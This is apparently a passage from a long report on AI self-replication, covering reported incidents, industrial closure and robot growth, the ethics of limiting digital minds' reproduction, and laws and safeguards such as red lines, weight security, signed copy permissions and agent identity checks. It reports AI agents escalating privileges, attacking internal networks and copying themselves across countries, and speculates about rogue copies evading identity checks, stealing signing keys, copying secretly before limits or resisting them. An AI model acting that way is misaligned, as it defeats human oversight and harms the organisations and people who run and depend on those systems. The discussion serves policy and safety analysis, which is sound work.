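A separate incident at OpenAI is closer to Gray's concern about company data centres. Agents there gave themselves greater privileges in software the company hosted, and attacked its internal networks more than once. If they had gained control of the machines that run OpenAI's models, they could in principle have started copies without moving the weights elsewhere. No outside group has publicly assessed how this happened.

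### Closure

All the copies described so far run on machines that people built. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine like itself. His solution was to give the machine a written description of itself. The machine follows the description to build its offspring, then copies the description into the offspring so that it can reproduce too. Cells use DNA in much this way, though von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

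*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) applied the scheme to small language models. Each model had learned to recite a program about 1,800 characters long, and running the program trained a new model to recite it. Hintze followed this for three generations and sampled 20 offspring from each. In every generation, at least 14 of the 20 were exact copies, and some went on to reproduce. Several leading AI models could write such a program. Hintze thinks it is still infeasible for a large model to train a successor from its own output in this way, although it can reproduce much more easily by copying its weights.

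Hintze's models need a computer and electricity, neither of which they make. He replies that no organism is strictly self-sufficient. A virus needs a host, and a human needs a mate and food containing amino acids that the body can't produce. This is a good answer to the question of whether AI could count as alive. For displacement, though, it matters whether people could withhold what AI needs, and they could do that by no longer making chips.

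Engineers use the word "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. The RepRap, a 3D printer that British engineers developed in the 2000s, could print the plastic parts for another RepRap, but people had to supply the motors, metal rods and electronics and assemble it. In 1980, a NASA study group designed, on paper, a Moon factory that would start with about 100 tons of equipment and copy itself in about a year. The group expected early versions to import light parts that were hard to make, such as electronics, from Earth.

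High closure isn't enough for runaway growth. Suppose a 100-ton factory can make 96% of its parts by weight, so each new factory needs 4 tons of parts from outside. If human suppliers provide 40 tons a year, the factories can build at most 10 new ones a year, whether there are 20 of them or 20,000. Growth is then steady, like the output of the central plant in the earlier growth cases, and it stops when the suppliers stop. To keep doubling, the factories need a supply of the missing parts that also keeps doubling, or they need to make those parts themselves.

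### Chips, power and robots

Chips are the hardest part for AI to make. Machines already carry silicon wafers around the most advanced chip plants, but people still install, adjust and repair the equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, employs tens of thousands of people. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. To reproduce a chip plant on their own, AI systems would also have to do the work of those suppliers.

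AI systems could run on older kinds of chips, which take less advanced machinery to make. But older chips do less work for each unit of electricity, so every copy would cost more to run, and making the chips still takes a large industry.

Power is easier to supply. Solar panels have no moving parts and can work for decades, so a data centre with its own panels and batteries might run unattended for a while. But the batteries, pumps and electronics fail sooner, and people currently replace them. To build more panels, AI systems would also need mines, furnaces and glassworks.

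Some AI systems could keep running on existing hardware long after the last human had left. If 5% of the chips in a data centre failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years, provided the power and cooling held out. But the AI population would shrink throughout. To outlast humanity, an AI would need robots that could maintain the whole chain of industry, and there are very few robots at present.

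Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Output had been doubling every six months, and at that rate it would reach 500,000 a year in about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects a shortage of precision reducers to limit production at around that level. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. Epoch AI thinks suppliers will raise the limit over time, and most other robot parts are not in short supply.

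These figures also don't measure closure, because people build the robots. A factory that makes a million robots a year with human labour is doing authorised copying on a large scale. To measure closure, we would need to know how much of the factory's work the robots do, and how much of the work of making their gearboxes is done by robots.

### How fast automated industry could double

If robots took over all that work, production might grow very quickly. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. In the second, robots replace those workers. In the third, very small machines build whatever physics allows.

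*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first stage could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. In its table, workers become twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and the number of manual workers doubles, which makes twelvefold, rounded to ten. People would still do the physical work in this stage, much as Samuel Butler expected them to spend their lives tending machines, so they could stop it if enough of them walked out together.

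*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that in the second stage, robot factories could build copies of themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using standard data on US industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

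A simple calculation shows what such estimates depend on. If machinery worth K produces new machinery worth Y each year, and all of it goes back into production, the stock doubles in about

0.69 × K/Y years

If machinery worth $150 million turns out $100 million of new machinery a year, the total would double in just over a year. If half of the new machinery only replaces what has worn out, doubling would take about two years. If a population of 16,000 humanoid robots doubled every year, it would exceed 4 billion in 18 years, more than the number of human workers today.

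Davidson and Hadshar call their work "a rough research note", and their estimate depends on the large assumption that AI can already do all the thinking that industry requires, including working out how to fix a machine that has failed in a way nobody has seen before. If people still have to do a few tasks of that kind, the second stage has not begun.

Slow-growing parts of industry could also hold back AI reproduction. If robots doubled every year but chips doubled only every three years, after six years there would be 64 times as many robots and only 4 times as many chips to control them. A new chip plant now takes several years to build and equip. AI-run companies might build plants faster or put weaker chips in their robots, but they can't double the whole economy every year without also doubling its slowest essential part.

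Davidson expects growth to accelerate as technology improves. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would set. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy running on them could not double its power supply every week. Weekly doubling would need the very small machines of the third stage, which don't exist.

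All this could also happen with human permission at every step. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. A government that believed its country could do so would have a strong reason to let the robot factories multiply. The growth would depend on human choices for as long as the factories needed labour, permits or land that humans could still refuse.

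### Measurements that would settle the question

The most informative measure of self-initiated copying would be the average number of lasting copies each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. The population grows if this number stays above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections.

Whether a population of AI copies grows depends on how often an attempt to copy succeeds and how many attempts each copy gets. Palisade measured the success rate. At 33%, a copy needs more than three attempts in its lifetime for the population to grow, and at 6% it needs about 17. A test network with no defenders can't show how many attempts a copy would get. A better test would pit the agents against a security team trying to find and remove the copies, run for weeks instead of hours, and make the agents pay for their hardware out of what they earned. Some trials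 should leave out any instruction to copy.

Uuk and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to responsibly collect fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities. No one should release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see whether it survives. Records of real incidents can provide some of this evidence if companies report how many copies ran, where they ran and how long it took to stop them.

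Self-sufficient reproduction is easier to measure safely, because industry keeps plenty of records. Companies could report how many hours of human work go into each new chip, robot and megawatt of power, including their suppliers' work. They could also measure how long a data centre, power station or chip plant can run without staff. If a plant can run for a month without people today and for a year in 2030, workers will be much less able to stop it by walking out.

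A fall in the average hours of human work wouldn't be enough to show that AI systems can reproduce without human help, because people could still stop the growth if even one essential job required them. The clearest proof would be a group of automated plants that built a second group like itself, including the chips, with no people on site.

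## The case for limiting AI reproduction and the case against

If humans can still stop an AI population from growing, they have to decide whether they should. The decision is easy for software that has no interests, because limiting its copying doesn't wrong it, but harder for the people from the facility, who might want children as much as we do.

### The baby reactor

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could reproduce as easily as software, by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor and getting a baby every few minutes. They think societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, because a few people with huge numbers of children they couldn't support would soon bankrupt the welfare system. At one baby every five minutes, a single reactor would produce about 105,000 children a year. Supporting them at $15 a day each would cost about $576 million a year.

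If limits would be acceptable for humans with reactors, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips and however they came into existence. A law against anyone having 100,000 children a year would be easier to defend under this principle than a law against "machines" having children, which would be hard to reconcile with it, because the first law would also restrict humans if they had reactors.

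So a limit on AI reproduction need not be discriminatory, but the comparison doesn't show that any particular limit is fair. A society with reactors would hardly forbid people to have any children at all, so the comparison doesn't support a total ban on new digital minds. It also doesn't support restricting a digital mind that takes 20 years to raise one child. In the reactor society, the people who vote for the limit have to live under it, whereas humans might set a limit that applied only to AIs.

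The comparison also would not justify every means of enforcement. For more than three decades China limited many couples to one child, and local officials sometimes made people have abortions or be sterilised against their will. Refusing to run a second copy of a program does not require imposing a medical procedure on anyone.

In most cases, a limit on AI reproduction would restrict a company, and a company that wants cheaper workers can't claim the same right to reproduce as people who want a family.

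### Permits and quotas

The simplest limit is to require a permit for each new mind and set a quota on permits. If the government issues the same number every year, the population grows as slowly as in the earlier central-plant case. If the quota is a percentage of the existing population, growth compounds. A population of one billion digital minds growing 1% a year would match today's human population in a little over 200 years.

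A quota on the number of AI minds would not limit how fast they run. An owner with 1,000 permits could run each mind at 1,000 times human speed and get as much work done as a million copies running at human speed. Limiting hardware instead would prevent this, but it would also restrict weather forecasting and many other harmless uses of computers.

Selection would also continue under a quota. If the government auctioned the permits, they would go to whichever minds earned the most, and those minds might have no time for music or friendship. A lottery would avoid this, provided the winners couldn't sell their permits.

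### A bond for each new mind

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. Suppose a copy costs $3 a day to run, as in the earlier wage example, and investments earn 3% a year after inflation. A bond of $36,500 would then support the copy forever. For a human who needs $15 a day for 80 years, the bond would be about $165,000.

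The bond would protect the welfare budget, at least until electricity prices rose and it no longer covered the bills, but it would do little for human wages. A company that charged $100 a day for the copy's work would recover the bond in a year. Even when pay had fallen to $3 a day, the copy would earn the company as much as any other $36,500 investment. The bond only makes owners pay the running costs in advance, so companies would keep making copies until wages fell to the same level as they would without it.

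It would also favour the rich. Someone who never ages could save enough to pay for thousands of descendants, while a poor couple might not be able to afford one.

### Votes shared among copies

A society could limit the political power that people gain by copying themselves without limiting the number of copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her vote with the copies. If she made 999 copies, she and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could win an election by copying supporters.

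A company has no vote to share, so a separate rule would have to cover the minds that companies create. Vote sharing would also become unfair over time. If each mind made one copy and split its vote equally with it, and every copy did the same, members of the tenth generation would have about a thousandth of a vote each, no matter how long they had lived and worked in the country.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a narrower rule that would reduce the political power only of copies made through illegal mass-copying. This removes the incentive to break the law, but it penalizes the copies for something their maker did. Neither rule would affect wages or the price of land.

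### Bans on copying without permission or without people

A ban on self-initiated copying would require a human to approve every copy, with the aim of preventing AI populations that nobody chose to create and nobody can easily stop. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI, describes agents that copy themselves onto other machines, including household devices, and keep acting after someone has shut down the original. It points out that nobody could shut down a collection of unregistered copies from a central point.

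Companies would lose little under a ban on copying AIs without human approval, since they could still approve as many copies as they liked. The ban would therefore not prevent authorised copies from displacing people. If the AIs had moral status, it would also be hard to justify letting their owners decide whether they could reproduce. Slaveholders often decided whether enslaved people could marry, and a mind that needed its owner's consent to have a child would be in a similar position. Approval by a public body that applied the same rules to everyone would be easier to defend.

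A ban on self-sufficient AI reproduction would keep some human labour necessary, so people could still halt the growth by walking out. But if the only human job left were to press a button each morning, the owner could easily replace anyone who refused. So the ban would have to protect work that many people do and that others couldn't quickly take over. Society would give up some of the output of fully automated industry, and humans could still lose most of their income while keeping those jobs.

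### A compulsory childhood

Another limit would make each new mind grow up slowly. In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) imagines robot children whose memories move into more adult devices as they mature. He would ban robot children that start out with adult intelligence, because a slow childhood would give parents time to bond with the child and influence its values. He thinks education, unlike programming, leaves a mind free to reject what its parents taught it.

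In the fourth growth case, the newcomers overtook humanity in about 20 years. If each new person couldn't build anyone until the age of 15, it would take about 93 years. The population would still grow exponentially, so a childhood alone would only delay the overtaking.

Giving artificial people the right to leave their makers might also remove the main reason to create them. Few companies would raise a worker for 15 years if the worker could then resign. Balistreri asks why anyone would build an artificial person they couldn't exploit, and doubts that many people would want one as a child. If he is right, this right would reduce the number of artificial people without a quota. But he also thinks that if people can't influence the values of intelligent machines through education, they may have to prevent machines from becoming persons at all.

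### Gibson on built-in death

Gibson considers a limit on lifespan instead. Designers could make an artificial mind's death as inevitable as ours by putting an instruction in its core code to shut it down irreversibly, perhaps at a set time after its activation or after a certain number of operations.

He gives several prudent reasons for this. If an artificial mind matters as much as a person, the people around it have a duty not to let it "starve" for lack of electricity or repairs. Unlike the same duty to a human, which ends when the human dies, this one might never end if the mind doesn't age. Deaths would also free resources for newcomers. Finally, many tyrants have lost power only by dying, and an ageless AI that seized power could keep it indefinitely. Gibson thinks such a takeover is unlikely, but he would want an extra safeguard in case the others failed.

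Gibson weighs this against the harm to the mind itself. He assumes that a designer could add the shutdown instruction without creating a different individual, so a mind that would have been ageless now has to die. Altering an embryo so that a person lives 40 years instead of 80 would be wrong. Gibson thinks imposing death on a mind with no natural lifespan is worse, because any death would be premature.

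Death might be good for an artificial mind that never ages. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl argued that people who lived forever could put everything off, and Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearably dull. Gibson replies that designers needn't make an artificial mind prone to procrastination or boredom. The mind could also invent new virtual worlds to explore, or delete its memory of a play and enjoy the play again. If it still grew tired of living, it could choose to die.

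He sees further problems in deciding who would die. Giving limited lifespans to some minds and not others would be a great injustice and might lead to revolt. He cautiously suggests that giving them to all might resemble genocide. He concludes that prudence favours an AI that ages, but that the reasons mostly serve human interests and don't justify the harm.

Human interests deserve some weight too, so Gibson can't settle the matter just by pointing out whom the limit benefits. But less harmful measures can bring most of the same benefits. At 3% interest, a bond that supports a mind forever costs only about 10% more than one that supports it for 80 years, which makes the endless duty of support affordable. In the earlier example, shortening lives to three years delayed the newcomers' majority by only about two years, while slowing births with a 15-year childhood delays it by more than 70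 years and kills no one.

The best argument for built-in death is that it could stop an AI tyrant, since an AI that has seized power won't respect fixed terms of office. But Gibson admits that such an AI might remove its shutdown instruction, design ageless successors, or copy itself just before it died. Law-abiding AIs would be less likely to do any of these things, so the limit would mainly constrain them.

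Our usual ideas of death also don't straightforwardly apply to humanlike AI, according to *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's newsletter. A mind restored from yesterday's backup might have died, or it might only have lost a day. To enforce a lifespan, a government would therefore have to control backups too. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts, raises the possibility that some digital minds won't care about being switched off, especially if it is painless. Built-in death would do less harm to a mind like that, but a designer could have removed its wish to live to make the limit look acceptable.

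### Protecting the minds themselves

Limits could also protect digital minds from their makers. A company or government that creates a million workers may not love them the way human parents usually love their children. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that AI reproduction needs regulation to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, either because their owners would treat them badly or because of how designers built them.

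Asking digital minds for their consent wouldn't be enough. Even if only one mind in a million would accept miserable work, an employer could copy that mind a million times. *Futures with Digital Minds* also notes that companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim feelings or rights, so mistreated minds might not complain.

The process of creating a mind can also harm it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a brain emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her developers' trial and error takes the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, and at one stage her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Bradley and Saad argue that making such minds safe could easily involve serious wrongs, and that we should delay creating them until we can resolve these problems.

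The welfare argument supports standards more directly than a quota, because it gives no reason to stop at a million copies if every copy has a good life. It does give a reason to start slowly, since a company that ran 100 copies of a new design for a year could discover that they were miserable before running 100 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the kinds of minds that society allows, and argues that the rules shouldn't require agreement about which systems are conscious, because people probably won't agree.

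Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, opposes making it a crime to create artificial persons, even when creating them is immoral. He considers artificial persons whose strongest desire is to serve us. If their lives are worth living, it isn't obvious that creating them harms them, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. Even if it does, he argues, the programmer is like a professor who hides other careers from a trusting student to steer her into philosophy. The professor has behaved badly, but imprisoning him would be excessive.

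The comparison covers only the harm to the student. Chomanski's simplest argument assumes that creating artificial servants doesn't harm anyone else, but people who lose their wages to a million copies could reasonably say that it harms them. A permit system could also rely mostly on fines. Chomanski answers that any licence is ultimately backed by force, which is true, but this applies to driving licences as well.

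### Whether digital minds have a right to reproduce

If freedom to have children is a basic right for humans, minds of equal moral status have a strong claim to it too. Bostrom and Shulman accept this freedom but think it must be adapted to beings with superhuman abilities. They compare this with campaign finance laws, which can limit what billionaires spend on political speech without denying them freedom of speech.

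An equal allowance would preserve much of this freedom. Suppose every person, human or digital, could have one child, counting a couple's two children as one each. Human numbers would stay roughly steady or fall slightly. The number of ageless minds would grow, but not exponentially, because each could reproduce only once. If 10,000 of them each built one descendant, and each descendant did the same a year later, their population would grow by 10,000 a year and take about 830,000 years to match the human population.

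The allowance would have to start early. If a billion digital minds were already running, it would add another billion a year, and they would outnumber humans in under eight years. Many humans who want three children would also object. But the allowance shows that a limit could apply equally to everyone and still prevent runaway growth, which answers the charge of discrimination better than any comparison with reactors.

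### Lives and benefits lost

Every effective limit would prevent some good lives. If a quota allows only 1 billion digital minds when 100 billion would have flourished, people who want the greatest total well-being will see an enormous loss, while those who think creating happy people is morally neutral will see none.

Even people who care about total wellbeing have reason to accept a temporary limit. Bostrom and Shulman point out that on such views it doesn't matter when or where good lives take place, so the extra minds could live later and in distant galaxies, where they wouldn't compete with humans for land. Bostrom and Shulman also want superintelligent digital minds to exist and thrive, so they don't see regulation as a way to keep the world for humans.

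The economic cost of a limit is harder to postpone. If unrestricted copying would bring the cure for a disease that kills a million people a year ten years sooner, a limit could lead to 10 million more deaths. Exempting medical research would help, but many companies would then claim that their work was medical research.

A tax might do less damage than a quota. In the wage example, each copy costs $3 a day to run, so a tax of $12 a day per copy would stop pay from falling below the $15 a day that a human needs. A copy whose medical research was worth $1,000 a day would still be well worth running. The tax would have to rise if wages elsewhere in the economy rose and people expected more than subsistence. Companies could also avoid it by moving their copies to a country without the tax.

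### Resentment among the restricted

AIs that wanted children might come to hate the people who stopped them from having any. An AI that expected a limit might copy itself in secret before the law took effect. If the limit stopped it from pursuing something it cared about deeply, it might even decide to fight.

Compensation could reduce this danger. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe something to AIs it restricts for public safety, and that it could compensate them once better protections existed. It could save the state of an early AI and run it again when there was more room. Such a promise would do little to reduce the danger unless the AIs had reason to believe humans would keep it.

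Granting AIs the right to reproduce would also carry risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports research into rights for digital people but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. An unlimited right to reproduce would give them such power wherever the larger group of voters wins elections.

### Systems without moral status

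Many of these objections don't apply to systems without moral status. Such a system has no reproductive freedom to lose, and an expiry date in its code doesn't harm it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. It says current AI systems may matter morally, but only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

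Software can push down wages and take over decisions from humans even if it feels nothing, so there could be good reasons to limit it. Governments already limit the number of fishing boats for reasons unrelated to whether boats have rights. A limit on software would still have economic costs, and it would still risk conflict, because a system could resist the limit without feeling anything.

Deciding which systems have moral status will be difficult. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even a system without feelings could be a person in the political sense that the philosopher John Rawls described, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. Companies would also have a reason to deny that their systems had moral status if stricter limits applied to those that did.

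While people remain unsure whether AIs are conscious, they have reason to prefer limits that would be acceptable in either case. Declining to run a new copy is such a limit because it deprives no existing mind of its life, whereas deleting an existing copy might kill someone.

### Who would control the permits

An authority strong enough to limit AI reproduction could abuse its power. A government could give permits to minds that supported the ruling party, or exempt its own soldiers and police. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they imagine an AI inspector that reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its other memories of the inspection. Such an inspector would protect a company's secrets, but not people whose government had made dissent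 a crime.

A limit on AI reproduction could also benefit established companies. New York City capped the number of its taxis in 1937, and by 2014 a single permit cost more than $1 million. If the first permits for digital minds went to the companies that already ran the most copies, those companies would gain a valuable privilege and a strong reason to keep newcomers out.

Giving every mind the same reproduction allowance would leave officials less room for favouritism than awarding permits case by case. A lottery could distribute any extra permits, and courts could hear appeals. But an authority would still have to count the minds and inspect the computers, and people who distrusted it might reasonably prefer a looser limit.

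## Rules on self-replicating AI and whether they can be enforced

No country issues permits for digital minds, and no major AI law caps the number of copies a company can run. Existing rules and proposals mostly deal with copying that an AI initiates itself, and many of them are not binding.

### Red lines without legal force

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar, California. Principle 22 of the Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The facility example is about quantity, which later rules rarely mention. But the principle does not ban such systems, and the word "designed" excludes systems that learn to copy themselves during training.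 About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the principles, which are an open letter with no legal force.

A stricter proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. Under its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI couldn't avoid it by designing a successor. Senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm when the scientists presented their red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but the statement doesn't bind any government.

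The words "be able to" make this a ban on an ability. If Pan and colleagues are right, AI systems already had the banned ability by December 2024. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives a narrower example of a red line, which forbids unauthorised self-replication but not the ability to self-replicate. Developers can test for an ability before releasing a model, but under a ban on the act, regulators have nothing to punish until a system has copied itself.

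In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations. It asks governments to agree on red lines, and on ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The campaign lists autonomous self-replication among its examples but doesn't endorse any specific red line, so people who disagree about the details can sign more easily. One signatory is Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that Anthropic tested on household devices. The organisers have since held workshops and met diplomats from more than twenty countries, but governments had not agreed on a treaty by early October 2026.

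### What European law requires

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the dangers that international bodies have identified. A recital explains a law's purpose but doesn't create duties by itself. The duties come from Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models but doesn't mention copying.

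The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), lists self-replication as one way that humans could lose control of a model. Loss of control is one of four risks that every company following the Code must assess. The company must define levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and can proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

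The Code doesn't prohibit a model that can copy itself. Each company decides what to allow and must explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which makes it harder to set an absurd limit. A company might reasonably conclude that a model capable of copying itself is safe because it can't escape the company's computers.

The Code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and that the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, while Meta declined. The Act binds all four when they sell in Europe, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

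### China and the United States

China's main standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, has described the danger in more detail. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The second version, from September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

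Preventing loss of control is one of the five principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In a passage about AI that increasingly improves itself, TC260 asks whether the technology's speed and direction may "exceed human anticipation and control" (translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

The frameworks aren't law. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes the third version as recommendations. But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the second version a standards roadmap, and some of this advice could become compulsory. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that rules from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by AI agents.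 Such behaviour would presumably include an agent copying itself without permission. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list two US measures that address loss of control: California's Senate Bill 53, which is in force, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators had introduced in Congress. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons, so a company could weaken any limits it had set on replication.

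### The companies' own thresholds

Early versions of these company frameworks dealt with replication directly. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources on their own and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. If a model came close to a threshold, DeepMind was supposed to plan stronger security and limits on the model's use.

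Two of DeepMind's rivals later gave replication a smaller role. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint based on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that passed would face more tests, but not automatically stricter safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI's framework made autonomous replication a "research category", meaning the company would study the danger without tying particular safeguards to it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of DeepMind's framework, which the company updated in April 2026.

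A decent argument for testing general skills instead is that an agent could probably do other dangerous things before it could survive on its own. But general tests don't show whether a model can get past identity checks, which may be the only barrier to its spreading.

The Global Call quotes a much firmer rule that OpenAI wrote for models with a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Under that rule, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company could easily adopt the same rule for replication, but it could also easily remove it.

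### Who approved the copy

Companies that sell AI start more copies of a system when they gain customers. On a server, these look the same as copies that an AI system started by itself, so a rule against self-initiated copying has to depend on who approved the copy.

Suppose an online shop tells its AI agent to keep the website running during a sale, and the agent starts 40 copies of itself to handle the extra traffic. Under the wording IDAIS proposed, this is a violation because nobody explicitly approved the copies, even though the owner is delighted with the result. Yet ordinary web software routinely adds copies of itself in busy periods, and the owner's instruction arguably implied permission.

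If a person had to approve every copy, approval would soon become a formality. At ten seconds each, one person working nonstop would need about 116 days to approve a million copies.

Permission with limits would work better. The shop's owner could authorise up to 50 copies until midnight on Sunday, using a digital signature that each server checks before it starts another copy. The 51st copy would be a clear breach. A regulator enforcing a quota could add up these permissions to find out how many copies a company was running. The system would fail if the agent stole the owner's key, persuaded the owner to sign for 5 million copies, or found a server that didn't check signatures.

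### Public weights, borders and rivals

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. If 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99.9% of them deleted it at their government's request, 100 would still have it, and any of them could publish it again.

A government could forbid developers to publish the weights of new models, but this would also deprive defenders of useful tools. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly on these grounds, so China might be reluctant to agree to a ban.

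Copies can also spread across borders faster than police can get evidence from abroad. In Palisade's test, a model spread through four countries in under three hours, while a formal request for evidence from another country often takes months.

How strongly rivals are tempted to break an agreement depends on what it forbids. A country has little to gain from AI systems that copy themselves without anyone's permission, since they might well attack its own computers first. A cap on authorised copying would be much harder to keep, because the extra copies would earn money and could help win a war. Even an agreement against unauthorised copying would require tests and safeguards that take time, so a company that skipped them could release its product before its competitors.

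Distrust makes any agreement harder to reach. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The suspicion has some basis, since a pause tends to favor whoever is ahead.

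IDAIS suggests letting AI companies sell on global markets only if their home country's rules pass an international audit. This would give companies that sell abroad a good reason to support strict rules at home, but it would have no effect on armies. The organisers of the Global Call suggest a treaty, national licences for advanced AI, and an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for nuclear material. Uranium is much easier to track than a file that anyone can copy, so AI inspectors would probably do better to count the chips that run the copies.

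### Securing the weights

The most direct way to stop a model from copying itself on its own initiative is to keep its weights out of its reach. Under the European Commission's Code, a company has to keep a register of every device that stores the weights of an unreleased model. It also has to encrypt the weights, set off an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and run its models inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to stop them from reaching other systems.

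Another measure in the Code is a limit on how much data a model can send out. A model with one terabyte of weights could copy itself out over a fast office connection in a little over two hours. If the company allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave the machines that hold the weights, the copying would take 100 days, and someone would probably notice.

These duties end when the developer publishes the weights. The Code also exempts any model less capable than at least one public model. That makes some sense, because a thief could download the better model instead. But every strong public release can then end the security duties for weaker private models, including any that are good at copying themselves.

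Locked storage also doesn't stop an agent from starting extra copies in the company's own data centre, where the weights are already loaded. It doesn't stop the 50-kilobyte agents described earlier from copying themselves either, because they don't carry a model. The company that runs their model could close their accounts, but only if it could tell which accounts were theirs.

### Tracking large computers

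IDAIS wants governments to register AI models and training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's law already has such a threshold. It presumes that a model belongs in the category with the strictest rules if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

A training threshold lets a government see who can make a powerful model, but not how many copies are running. One registered training run can lead to a million copies or none. To track the number of copies, a government would have to monitor the machines that run models after training.

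Large populations of AI copies would be hard to hide. If each copy needs a chip that draws one kilowatt, including cooling, a million copies need a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Satellites can see a data centre that size, and the local power company would know about it. But a hundred copies would use only about as much electricity as 80 American homes, and a model spread across people's television boxes would not appear on a register of data centres.

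Tracking is therefore more useful against a company that runs hundreds of millions of authorised copies than against a few hundred rogue ones. The rogue copies would have to multiply and acquire far more hardware before they could take much of the economy from humans, which would make them easier to find but might also make them much harder to remove.

### Identifying agents

Model identification is one of the optional safety measures in the Code. Every approved copy could carry a signed digital identity, and banks, cloud companies and websites could refuse to deal with agents without one. If two copies used the same identity in different places, the registry could spot the duplicate, as police do when two cars have the same number plate.

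A rogue copy could get around identity checks by stealing an identity, pretending to be human, or sticking to websites that don't check. But the checks could make it unprofitable even if it kept some of its customers. The rogue copy in the earlier example, which paid $50 a day for its hardware, would run out of money if checks cut its daily income from $60 to $45.

The checks would also affect people. To keep out unregistered agents, a website may have to ask every visitor to prove they are human, and some people have good reasons to stay anonymous.

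### Reporting escapes

Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. Such breaches include a model accessing or transferring its own weights from secure storage. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

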